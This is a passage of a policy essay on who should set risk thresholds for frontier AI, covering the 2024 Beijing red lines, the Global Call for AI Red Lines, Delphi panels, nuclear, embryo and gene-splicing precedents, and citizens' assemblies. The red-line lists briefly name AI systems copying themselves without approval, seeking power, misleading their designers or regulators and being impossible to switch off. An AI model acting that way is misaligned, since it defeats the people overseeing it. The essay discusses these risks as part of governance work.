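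According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in the Paris discussion acknowledged that thresholds are full of value judgements and that a bias towards quantification can hide them. For example, a figure such as one in a billion looks like an engineering result, although somebody had to decide that one in a million was not safe enough. Participants wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to keep taking part in setting thresholds.

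Participants also warned against groupthink. Developers tend to set thresholds for the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI acting autonomously. Participants wanted this list reassessed regularly against a wider range of possible harms. They also cautioned against a single standard for all three, because cybercrime was established and well documented, while autonomous AI was a newer concern.

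### Red lines

Some experts have tried to name the limits themselves. Schuett and colleagues use "red line" to mean a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A company that reaches an ordinary capability threshold, by contrast, can continue once it has added enough protection.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, produced a consensus statement in Beijing in March 2024. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University were among those who signed it. They proposed five red lines:

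- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval
- taking actions to increase its own power unduly
- substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Agreement between scientists from rival countries was an achievement, and it shows that concern about these harms extends beyond California. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are as open to interpretation as the companies' thresholds, and no one was responsible for enforcing the statement. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026, and a model with that rating has probably crossed the fourth red line. OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards, whereas the scientists'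 red line would have ruled the model out.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The OECD counted more than 200 prominent signatories at the start, and the campaign's website later listed more than 300. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief information security officer, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law.

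The signatories didn't agree on what the lines should be. The organisers offer examples, such as keeping nuclear launch decisions away from AI and banning AI that nobody can switch off, but they endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably explains how the Call attracted so many people with different views, but it also postponed defining the lines, which is the hardest part of the work.

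In the following months the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six concerns came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They see this as potential convergence on what is unacceptable, but it is better evidence of agreement on which harms to worry about, because two people can both fear mass manipulation and disagree about how much of it should trigger a ban.

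By September 2026, heads of government had taken up the idea. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wanted states to agree on limits. Two weeks later, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed, so the proposal would give a say to some of the people whom American and European rules leave out. But the leaders named no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

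The organisers of the Call and other groups responded within days in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), objecting that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They asked governments to turn those limits into a common, independently verified threshold for AI that improves itself. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed an international body for one part of the problem, containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

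The Call's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that talks on autonomous weapons, one of the Call's example red lines, ended in November with a promise of more talks and no firm commitment. Days later, the UN chief asked for safeguards by late 2027, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

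### Berkeley's recommendations on intolerable risk

Deepika Raman and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* to help companies and governments act on the promises they made in Seoul. The team could go into more detail than the red-line campaigners because it was making its own proposal and did not have to negotiate a consensus.

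"Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence" covers eight categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It advises aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because the data are limited and the models change quickly. It also recommends setting the limits in advance instead of waiting for harm and then trying to reduce it.

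Governments have taken up only part of this list. The EU's Code of Practice, published months later, requires companies to assess manipulation but not discrimination, and the American state laws cover neither. Those omissions may be right for rules about catastrophes, but no expert finding requires them. None of these governments has adopted a Berkeley recommendation as a binding limit.

### Collecting expert judgement by the Delphi method

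The scientists in Beijing negotiated a joint text, and the survey respondents answered once without hearing one another's reasons. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines private answers with an exchange of reasons:

1. A facilitator recruits a panel and sends each member the same questions.
2. Members answer separately, with an estimate and their reasons.
3. The facilitator returns a summary of the answers and reasons to everyone, without names.
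4. Members reconsider and answer again, and the facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers settle.

Anonymity lets a junior virologist contradict a Nobel laureate, and lets the laureate change position without embarrassment. In an early experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first, and about twice the lowest after five rounds of questionnaires. The narrowing doesn't prove that the final estimates were accurate, because people also drift towards the middle to avoid standing out. One member of the OECD's expert group suggested reporting the distribution of answers instead of relying on consensus, which would show any remaining disagreement.

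The method suits many of the questions behind a capability threshold. In the outbreak example, some panel members might think that 100 people a year attempt an attack and others 1,000. Someone who knows the police records could explain why one figure is more plausible, and the others could revise their estimates. Later evidence could show whose estimate was closer.

Expert panels help much less with deciding how much risk to tolerate than with estimating it. Even if the whole panel agreed that a model would add 100 expected deaths a year, a member who accepts up to 10 would want to block it and one who accepts up to 1,000 would want to release it.

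Further rounds might bring the two closer together if one of them had forgotten the model's medical benefits or the size of the population at risk. But the panel's final answer would depend heavily on who was on it. If five of nine members accept 10 deaths and four accept 1,000, the median (middle) answer is 10, and the model may multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most 1.1. If someone who accepts 1,000 replaced one of the five, the median would rise to 1,000 and the limit to 11, and no later evidence could show that the new member was wrong.

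### Experts close to the industry, or to one another

Critics can object that expert panels only replace one interested party with another. The Oxford survey included employees of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and developers took part in the Paris discussion. Experts outside the companies may still depend on them for access, funding or future jobs.

The experts may also share a school of thought. Bengio took part in the survey and the consultation, helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, and signed both the Global Call and the scientists' letter of October 2026. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the survey, signed the Global Call too. Consultation participants recommended the 2024 paper Schuett co-wrote more often than any other publication. None of this is improper in a small field, but separate statements by the same people don't independently confirm each other.

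Other researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, didn't sign the October letter, and according to Reuters he has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. A panel with no one who shares his view would probably underestimate how much experts disagree about the danger.

An organiser can reduce these problems by publishing members' financial interests, recruiting known dissenters and limiting how many members come from one place. The rules for the EU's scientific panel, for example, limit how many members share a nationality. Publishing the spread of answers would also stop a majority from presenting its view as everyone's. The survey suggests that experts don't simply take the industry's side, since companies setting thresholds alone received its lowest score. However, four in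 five of the respondents who gave a sector worked outside the private sector.

These measures make a panel's estimates more trustworthy, but they don't give even a perfectly balanced panel the right to decide how much danger other people must live with, because nobody chose its members for that. The panel could instead provide a table of how many deaths to expect at each level of capability, which its members are qualified to estimate, with the range of their disagreement beside each figure. LeCun and Bengio might give very different estimates, and whoever sets the limit would need to see both.

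## How thresholds were set for gene splicing, embryo research and nuclear power

AI is one of several technologies for which public bodies have had to consider setting limits. In 1977 a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, settled the terms on which local laboratories could splice genes. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, published a figure for how much risk a nuclear plant may add to its neighbours' lives. In 1990 Britain's Parliament limited research on human embryos to their first 14 days, on the advice of a committee chaired by a philosopher.

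### Gene splicing in Cambridge, 1976 to 1977

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, moves genes from one organism into another. In 1974 several of the biologists who had developed the technique feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, and asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could restart if laboratories took precautions to contain the organisms, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda.

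Asilomar is the closest precedent for the AI companies' safety frameworks. To their credit, the scientists who wanted to do the research noticed the danger first and held back before anyone required them to. They also decided among themselves which dangers to discuss and how much protection was enough.

On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released guidelines based on this approach. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. According to The Press' *One city's concern* (1977), they covered NIH's own scientists and federally funded university researchers, but not industry.

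On the day of the release, Cambridge City Council held the first of two crowded hearings on Harvard University's plan for a gene-splicing laboratory. At the second, on 7 July, councillors voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on P3 and P4 experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. They also voted to set up a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members, and he explained his reasoning in a letter to the council dated 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute, and he doubted he could find any without fixed views. He also mentioned the problem of "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation controlling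 the experimentation". Critics of AI developers make much the same objection today.

Sullivan picked residents instead. They included the city's health commissioner, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. The ninth was Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who later wrote a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*. Three members had medical training, so the board was less of a lay body than people sometimes suggest, but none of its members spliced genes. It was a forerunner of the citizens' assemblies that governments have since held on climate change, although one official chose its members instead of drawing lots.

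The board worked from the late summer until January 1977. Sullivan had let it hire scientific consultants, demand reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and inspect laboratory designs. It recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with further conditions. Laboratory technicians had to be represented on the universities' biohazard committees, and everyone doing the work had to have safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. The representation rule gave a say to the people who would fall ill first if something escaped.

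The board could not put a number on the risk it was accepting, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that an altered bacterium would escape and harm someone. Its members compared the options and decided that supervised research was acceptable. The Harvard Crimson found that both sides of the scientific dispute respected the result. Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's "sober judgement".

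In February the council considered the recommendations. Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban on the research, but after losing that vote he joined the other eight councillors in unanimously approving the board's plan (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). By the end of the year the city had a standing Biohazards Committee of citizens to oversee the laboratories. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three former members of the review board advising the committee on how to do its job.

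NIH began relaxing the containment levels within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. The city's oversight lasted longer, and in 1981 the council extended its rules to companies. The episode shows that residents with expert help could decide the question in months, and that scientists on the losing side would accept the answer. It can't show that the safeguards were strong enough, because the feared outbreak never happened.

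### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978. The next year, a US government report suggested that researchers could study human embryos for up to 14 days, but the limit never became American law, according to the Baker Institute (2022). The British government appointed an inquiry into the question under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982 and published her report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). The inquiry's 16 members came from medicine, law and other professions. One of them, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, could explain to the others how an embryo changes from day to day.

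The main biological reason for choosing 14 days was the primitive streak, a groove that appears at about that time and marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it isn't yet the beginning of one particular person. But Warnock wanted the law to name a number of days instead of a stage of development. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains that she thought a successful law needed certainty, and that inspectors could apply and monitor a fixed number consistently. Testing for the streak would have needed a specialist's judgement, probably that of the researcher who wanted to continue.

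Critics have called the choice arbitrary. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* points out that twinning is an odd basis for the rule, because no research embryo will ever become a person, let alone two. That is a fair criticism of the biological argument, but it weakens the rule less, because people who disagreed about what an embryo is could still agree on a limit, and any nearby limit would have had the same weakness. The agreement was still incomplete, since three committee members opposed all embryo research and said so in the report.

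Parliament took six years to act. Meanwhile, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes, researchers were working on embryos with no binding law to restrain them. In 1985 the profession set up its own voluntary licensing body, which followed the committee's proposals. The same year a bill to ban the research won a large majority at its first main vote in the House of Commons, and failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. When the government brought in its own bill, members of both houses could choose between banning embryo research and permitting it for limited purposes, and they voted to permit it.

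The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the law takes to be no later than the end of the 14th day. Breaking the limit is a crime, as Warnock (2017) stressed. A new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), licenses the research.

The 14-day limit has lasted for more than three decades, but for most of that time nobody was able to break it. Scientists first kept embryos alive up to the limit in 2016, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. Soon afterwards researchers began to argue for a later limit, and the HFEA has now recommended 28 days, as the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. A limit comes under pressure once it stops people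 from doing something they otherwise could. An AI company can change its own framework, but neither the researchers nor the regulator can change this limit without persuading Parliament, in public.

### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

American reactors operated for decades before anyone specified how safe they had to be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but left regulators to decide what that meant. They had no method for calculating the risk from a whole plant until 1975. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain its safety philosophy better, and the agency's standing committee of expert advisers asked for numerical goals.

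The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, covers the next seven years of work. The advisers published a trial set of goals in October 1980. Nourbakhsh describes setting such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task", separate from the technical task of estimating risk. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a proposal for public comment in February 1982, revised it the next year, spent two years testing it against past decisions, and adopted the final policy in August 1986.

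The policy starts with a principle in plain words, that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. Two numbers give it a meaning. The first concerns quick deaths from a reactor accident. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of such a death should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year at the time, so the calculation is:

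5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000, or 5 in 10 million a year.

Suppose 2,000 people live within a mile of a nuclear plant. On average, one of them dies each year in a car crash, a fall or some other accident. The plant is allowed to add one more death every thousand years.

The second number applies the same 0.1 per cent limit to cancer. Around 2 people in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so a plant may add at most 2 deaths a year per million people living within 10 miles. The NRC had first proposed 50 miles. The shorter distance made the goal stricter, even with the same percentage, because an average over 50 miles would include many people who live too far away to be in much danger.

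The NRC defended the figure of 0.1 per cent by saying that the added risk would be low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about it. Whether or not that reason is convincing, a public body gave it openly, and people could object before the figure took effect. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed neighbour. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, had suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life, although he wanted designers to aim far lower. The NRC's two goals add up to 2.5 in a million, a quarter of the trade association's figure, but they apply to an average neighbour rather than the most exposed one.

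The goals have less legal force than their precision suggests. The NRC uses them to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether a costly safety improvement is worth ordering, but not to license individual plants. In 1990 the commissioners noted that the plants they had sampled appeared to be safer than the goals required, but that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

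Engineers also found the goals awkward to apply to a single plant, so the NRC derived simpler measures from them. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. Koessler and her co-authors recommend the same kind of derivation for AI, but it was difficult even for reactors. The NRC's staff spent years trying to define a "large release" for an earlier version of the measure and gave up in 1993. That is a reason to be patient with efforts to define "meaningful uplift" for AI.

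The 0.1 per cent figure has not changed since 1986, even after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, but the rules around it are now changing. Companies may propose their own measures of risk for new types of reactor, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) adds that the NRC must find these measures acceptable. The agency also changed its proposal on health objectives after hearing from reactor companies and others, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

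The NRC wants to drop the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", according to McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. For 50 years that principle has pushed exposures well below the legal maximum, which isn't changing. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is only removing ambiguity. But without the principle, a plant has no reason to go much below the maximum unless another rule or its own habits give it one. Anyone who writes a limit on AI risk will have to decide whether to also require reducing risk below that limit where doing so is inexpensive.

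### Who decided what

| Decision | Gene splicing in Cambridge | Embryo research in Britain | Nuclear safety goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Council and city manager: danger to public health in the city | Warnock committee, then Parliament: wrongful use of human embryos | NRC: deaths among a plant's neighbours |
| Tolerance | Residents' board, then the council | Parliament, on the committee's advice | NRC, after public comment |
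| Capability, or its equivalent | NIH: experiments that need P3 or P4 containment | Committee: growth beyond 14 days | NRC and its advisers: how often the core is damaged |
| Test | University biohazard committees | A count of days, which the regulator can inspect | Risk calculations by plant owners and NRC staff |
| Consequence | NIH containment and the city's additions | A criminal offence, by Act of Parliament | New regulations or upgrades, at the NRC's discretion |
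| Revision | Council for its own rules, NIH for the levels | Parliament | NRC |
| Time taken | 7 months from pause to ordinance | 8 years from inquiry to Act | 7 years from the advisers' request to the policy |
| Did it hold? | Oversight did, but NIH relaxed the levels | Yes, though nobody could reach it until 2016 | Yes, but only as guidance |

Scientists and engineers supplied most of the technical content in all three cases, but they did not make the final decision about how much risk, or offence to other people's moral beliefs, was acceptable.

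### How far the comparison with AI goes

The harms from AI are harder to measure. OECD participants in Paris gave a similar warning about copying aviation's numbers, and the nuclear case supports their warning, since the NRC distrusted its own estimates even though it could inspect plants valve by valve. The NRC also left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk, and promised instead to do whatever was necessary to keep it very low. Most capability thresholds for AI are about people who mean to do harm, so the nuclear risk that most resembles the AI outbreak is sabotage, for which the NRC never set a number.

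This is a reason not to borrow the NRC's calculations, but a much weaker reason not to borrow the Cambridge procedure. Cambridge residents faced a hazard that nobody could quantify and experts who disagreed, yet they still said what they would accept and on what conditions. The situation with AI is roughly the same as the one they faced.

The 0.1 per cent rule is also a poor fit for AI because it limits the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths. It keeps that total small only because few people live within a mile of a reactor, whereas a model that helps to start a pandemic endangers everyone on Earth. If each of 8 billion people faced an annual risk of 5 in 10 million, a single model would cause 4,000 expected deaths a year, four times the loosest tolerance in the outbreak example. An AI limit would therefore have to cap total expected deaths. The NRC's advisers pointed out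 the same flaw in the agency's cancer goal in 1985, noting that it took no account of how many people were affected.

AI also changes faster. The 14-day rule stood for 26 years before any laboratory could test it, whereas an AI company may cross a threshold within months of writing it. If a regulator had started work on an AI safety goal in 2019, when OpenAI released the early text generator GPT-2, and had taken as long as the NRC, it would be finishing about now. Cambridge took seven months, largely because its board adopted the NIH levels as they stood and decided what to allow at each, instead of classifying experiments itself. A public body could do the same with the industry's definitions of AI capabilities, but it would have to monitor them, because anyone who later rewrites the definitions also changes how much protection the public limit gives.

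The decision in Cambridge was easier because less money was at stake than there is in AI: the laboratories belonged to universities and the gene-splicing industry had barely begun. The same is mostly true of embryo research. But the NRC wrote its goals for nuclear power while a large industry was lobbying for looser ones, and still chose a stricter number. Less encouragingly, in 2026 the NRC is rewriting its radiation rules under a president who wants to quadruple nuclear output, partly to power data centres for AI.

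The bodies that set the earlier thresholds controlled the territory where the harm would fall, and a government setting AI thresholds would not. If Harvard's biologists had moved to a town with no rules, the people of Cambridge would have been safer, but a country that restricts its own AI developers is still exposed to models from other countries. National limits can spread without a treaty, and the Baker Institute found that many countries, especially in Europe and North America, adopted some version of the 14-day rule on embryo research. But a country that allowed the research for longer did not endanger anyone in the countries that stopped at 14 days, so those countries could wait for others to follow.

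## Public deliberation on AI risk: what has been tried and what is proposed

Several campaigners now want a citizens' assembly on AI, similar to the Cambridge review board but with members drawn by lot. Governments in Ireland and France have convened such assemblies on abortion and climate change. On AI, companies and researchers have mostly run surveys and online forums, and the best-known of these asked people what worried them but not how much risk they would accept.

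### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers of an assembly begin by inviting a large random sample of residents. Most decline, so the organisers draw lots again among those who accept, this time balancing the group to resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. Jenny Stefanotti, host of the Denizen podcast, compares serving on an assembly to jury duty, except that members produce policy recommendations.

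Members usually meet over several weekends, and organisers often pay them for their time. Specialists and campaigners with different views give evidence and answer questions. Members then talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the most confident speakers from taking over. At the end they draft recommendations and vote on them.

Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, argues on the same podcast that selection by lot removes electoral incentives. Members can't stand for re-election, so they have no donors to please. They also have no product to launch, unlike the AI companies' boards. DemNext adds that AI affects everyone but nobody can take part in every decision, and that drawing lots lets people take turns.

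An assembly has to be large enough that its decision doesn't depend on who happens to be drawn. Suppose 55 per cent of a population would accept 10 extra expected deaths a year from an AI model, and 45 per cent would accept 1,000. A panel of nine people drawn by lot would have a majority for 1,000 about 38 per cent of the time. With 150 members, as in the French climate convention, that would happen about 10 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that everyone drawn agrees to serve, but real assemblies include only those who accept, and they probably care more about the subject than the general population does.

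### The 2023 exercise with OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit that tries to involve the public in decisions about technology, asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe. OpenAI was the "committed audience", meaning it agreed to meet some of the participants and respond to the results, but did not agree to act on them. The nonprofit's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the method and findings.

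The participants matched the census by age, sex, income and region. Over two weeks, they voted on ways to finish a sentence about what they most wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". In each vote they chose between two endings shown side by side, and they could also add endings of their own. The software then ranked every ending by how often it had won. This is an efficient way to sort a long list, because the 136 endings made 9,180 possible pairs but each person had to judge only a few.

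The highest-ranked ending was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely on something they don't understand. The second was a call for "sufficient regulations", and the lowest was a call to drop regulations and let the technology develop unchecked. When the organisers grouped the endings by subject, oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific kind of harm. Misuse, which included scams, disinformation and weapons, ranked highest among the harms.

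Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. One, who used ChatGPT every day, worried that people would lose the ability to think for themselves and saw this happening to herself. Another learned during the session that a chatbot doesn't generally update itself from what users tell it, and wished somebody had made this public. Assemblies hear evidence before they vote because participants may lack basic facts like this one, which a conversation can supply.

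OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. It pointed to work already under way and said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations, but it set no deadline and promised no specific change. Two months later, its first Preparedness Framework set thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous models, but not for overreliance. That may have been sensible, since the framework was about catastrophes and losing the habit of thinking is a slow harm, but the participants' main concern had no publicly visible effect on the thresholds.

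The exercise couldn't have produced a threshold anyway, because it ranked concerns. A ranking can help to choose which harms to cover, but not how much added risk to accept. Someone who ranks misuse first may accept more of it than someone who ranks it tenth, if the first person expects more from AI. The main exercise also wasn't deliberation, since people voted alone and heard no evidence. Only the six people at the roundtable had a discussion, and the organisers recruited them from the first participants who volunteered for one.

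### Later exercises, and one question about acceptable risk

AI companies have since consulted many more people. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore lists the main attempts. OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of gathering public input. In 2023 and 2024, Meta ran online forums, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, about issues such as how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles for a chatbot from the views of about 1,000 Americans. The model trained on them gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard model.

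All these exercises were about how a chatbot should behave. That is an easier decision for a company to hand over, because a chatbot that follows the public's principles can still go on sale on the planned date. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could support. She also notes that a small internal team, with advice from some outside experts, wrote the new principles Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic did not repeat its 2023 trial for these principles, although the trial had worked by the company's own measure.

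A survey of 933 people in Australia came closer to measuring how much AI risk the public would tolerate. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland reports the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). He found that 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he says carries a one in 30 million risk of death per flight. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

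Noetel concludes that AI is far riskier than the public will tolerate. The answer about aviation supports him, but the last answer is less clear. If half the respondents refused the bargain, many of the others were presumably willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is 300,000 times the risk of a single flight. The units differ, since a catastrophe would kill many people at once and a person may fly often, but no choice of units would remove so large a difference. People seem to want AI to be as safe as aviation when asked only about the danger, but to accept much more risk when offered a large benefit. These answers fit the argument by Fischhoff and his co-authors that people accept options and not risks alone.

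The survey can't show what respondents would say after thinking about the question. An interviewer could read someone both of their answers and ask which one they want a regulator to use. Surveys rarely do this, but an assembly could spend a whole weekend on it.

### Polls on who should decide

Pollsters have asked Americans who should control AI more often than how much risk it may add. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by the progressive group Navigator Research, asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry were picked by 48 per cent, a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration by 33 per cent, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21 per cent each. Another 17 per cent trusted none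 of those on the list.

Other polls have found similar views. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in late September, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But an AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), also found little confidence in either party to manage AI.

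One poll did offer the public as an answer, and Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Few people would side with the billionaires, so their agreement is weak evidence about who should set a biological threshold. The poll was also done for a campaign. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost a congressional primary this year, commissioned it for his new nonprofit, Who Decides. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a political fund partly financed by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him, while one with money from Anthropic supported him.

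The results of the other two polls depend heavily on the word "independent". A legislator can learn from it whom people distrust, but someone still has to choose the experts, and the experts still have to choose a number for the threshold. Respondents supported standards but were not asked how strict they should be.

Question wording can also change poll results substantially. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls. A CBS News poll in mid-September found that 55 per cent wanted companies to stop or slow down. About a week later, Quinnipiac found 77 per cent, but its options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". Some of the 22-point gap may come from the different samples, but the extra words probably account for much of it because they gave people a reason and an end point. Frazier (2026),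 in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls provide "only broad indicators" of what the public thinks of different proposals.

Company leaders have also stated their views on risk tolerance. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI explaining how his company's approach differs from Anthropic's: "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. She replies that nobody elected him to make that choice, which is the legitimacy objection again, and that most people would refuse the bargain if they had a say. Her evidence for the second claim is that 57 per cent of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent want a pause to put safeguards in place. That evidence is too weak for the claim, because most of those people would also accept some bad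 things happening, as they do with cars. Altman didn't specify how much harm he considers acceptable, and the pollsters didn't ask the public how much it would accept.

### What advocates want assemblies to decide

Landemore called for global deliberation on AI, with members chosen at random, as early as 2023. Her newest plan, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, includes a role for an assembly. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments keep racing because they can't trust one another to slow down. They compare this to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag, which would feed everyone for days, only if they all hold their places. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and if one does, the stag escapes.

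To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down. A developer that races gains 2 whatever the other does, and one that slows down while the other races gains 0. A developer that thinks the other will slow down with probability *p* expects to gain 3*p* by slowing down, which is better than racing only if *p* is above two-thirds. If both put *p* at 50 per cent, both race. If something raises that estimate to 80 per cent, both expect to gain more by slowing down, and neither has to be forced.

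Landemore and Tang think that raising it takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying. But the companies engage these evaluators and write the thresholds they apply, so their findings can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

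The plan depends on cooperation being worth more to each government than racing. If the first to build a much stronger AI would dominate the others for good, racing while the other side held back could be worth more than cooperating. Each side would then do better by racing whatever the other did, and an assembly acting as witness could not change that. President Trump described this case when he said that whoever wins AI wins. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but the governments have to believe it before an assembly can help them.

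An assembly of people drawn by lot from many countries would have no stake in any company, but its members couldn't inspect a model, so they would have to rely on what evaluators told them. They could decide for themselves how much risk justifies a slower pace. Since the proposal opposes thresholds that companies define, the assembly's natural task would be to set this tolerance, with some influence on consequence. No state would back the assembly, so its authority would depend on the trust it created.

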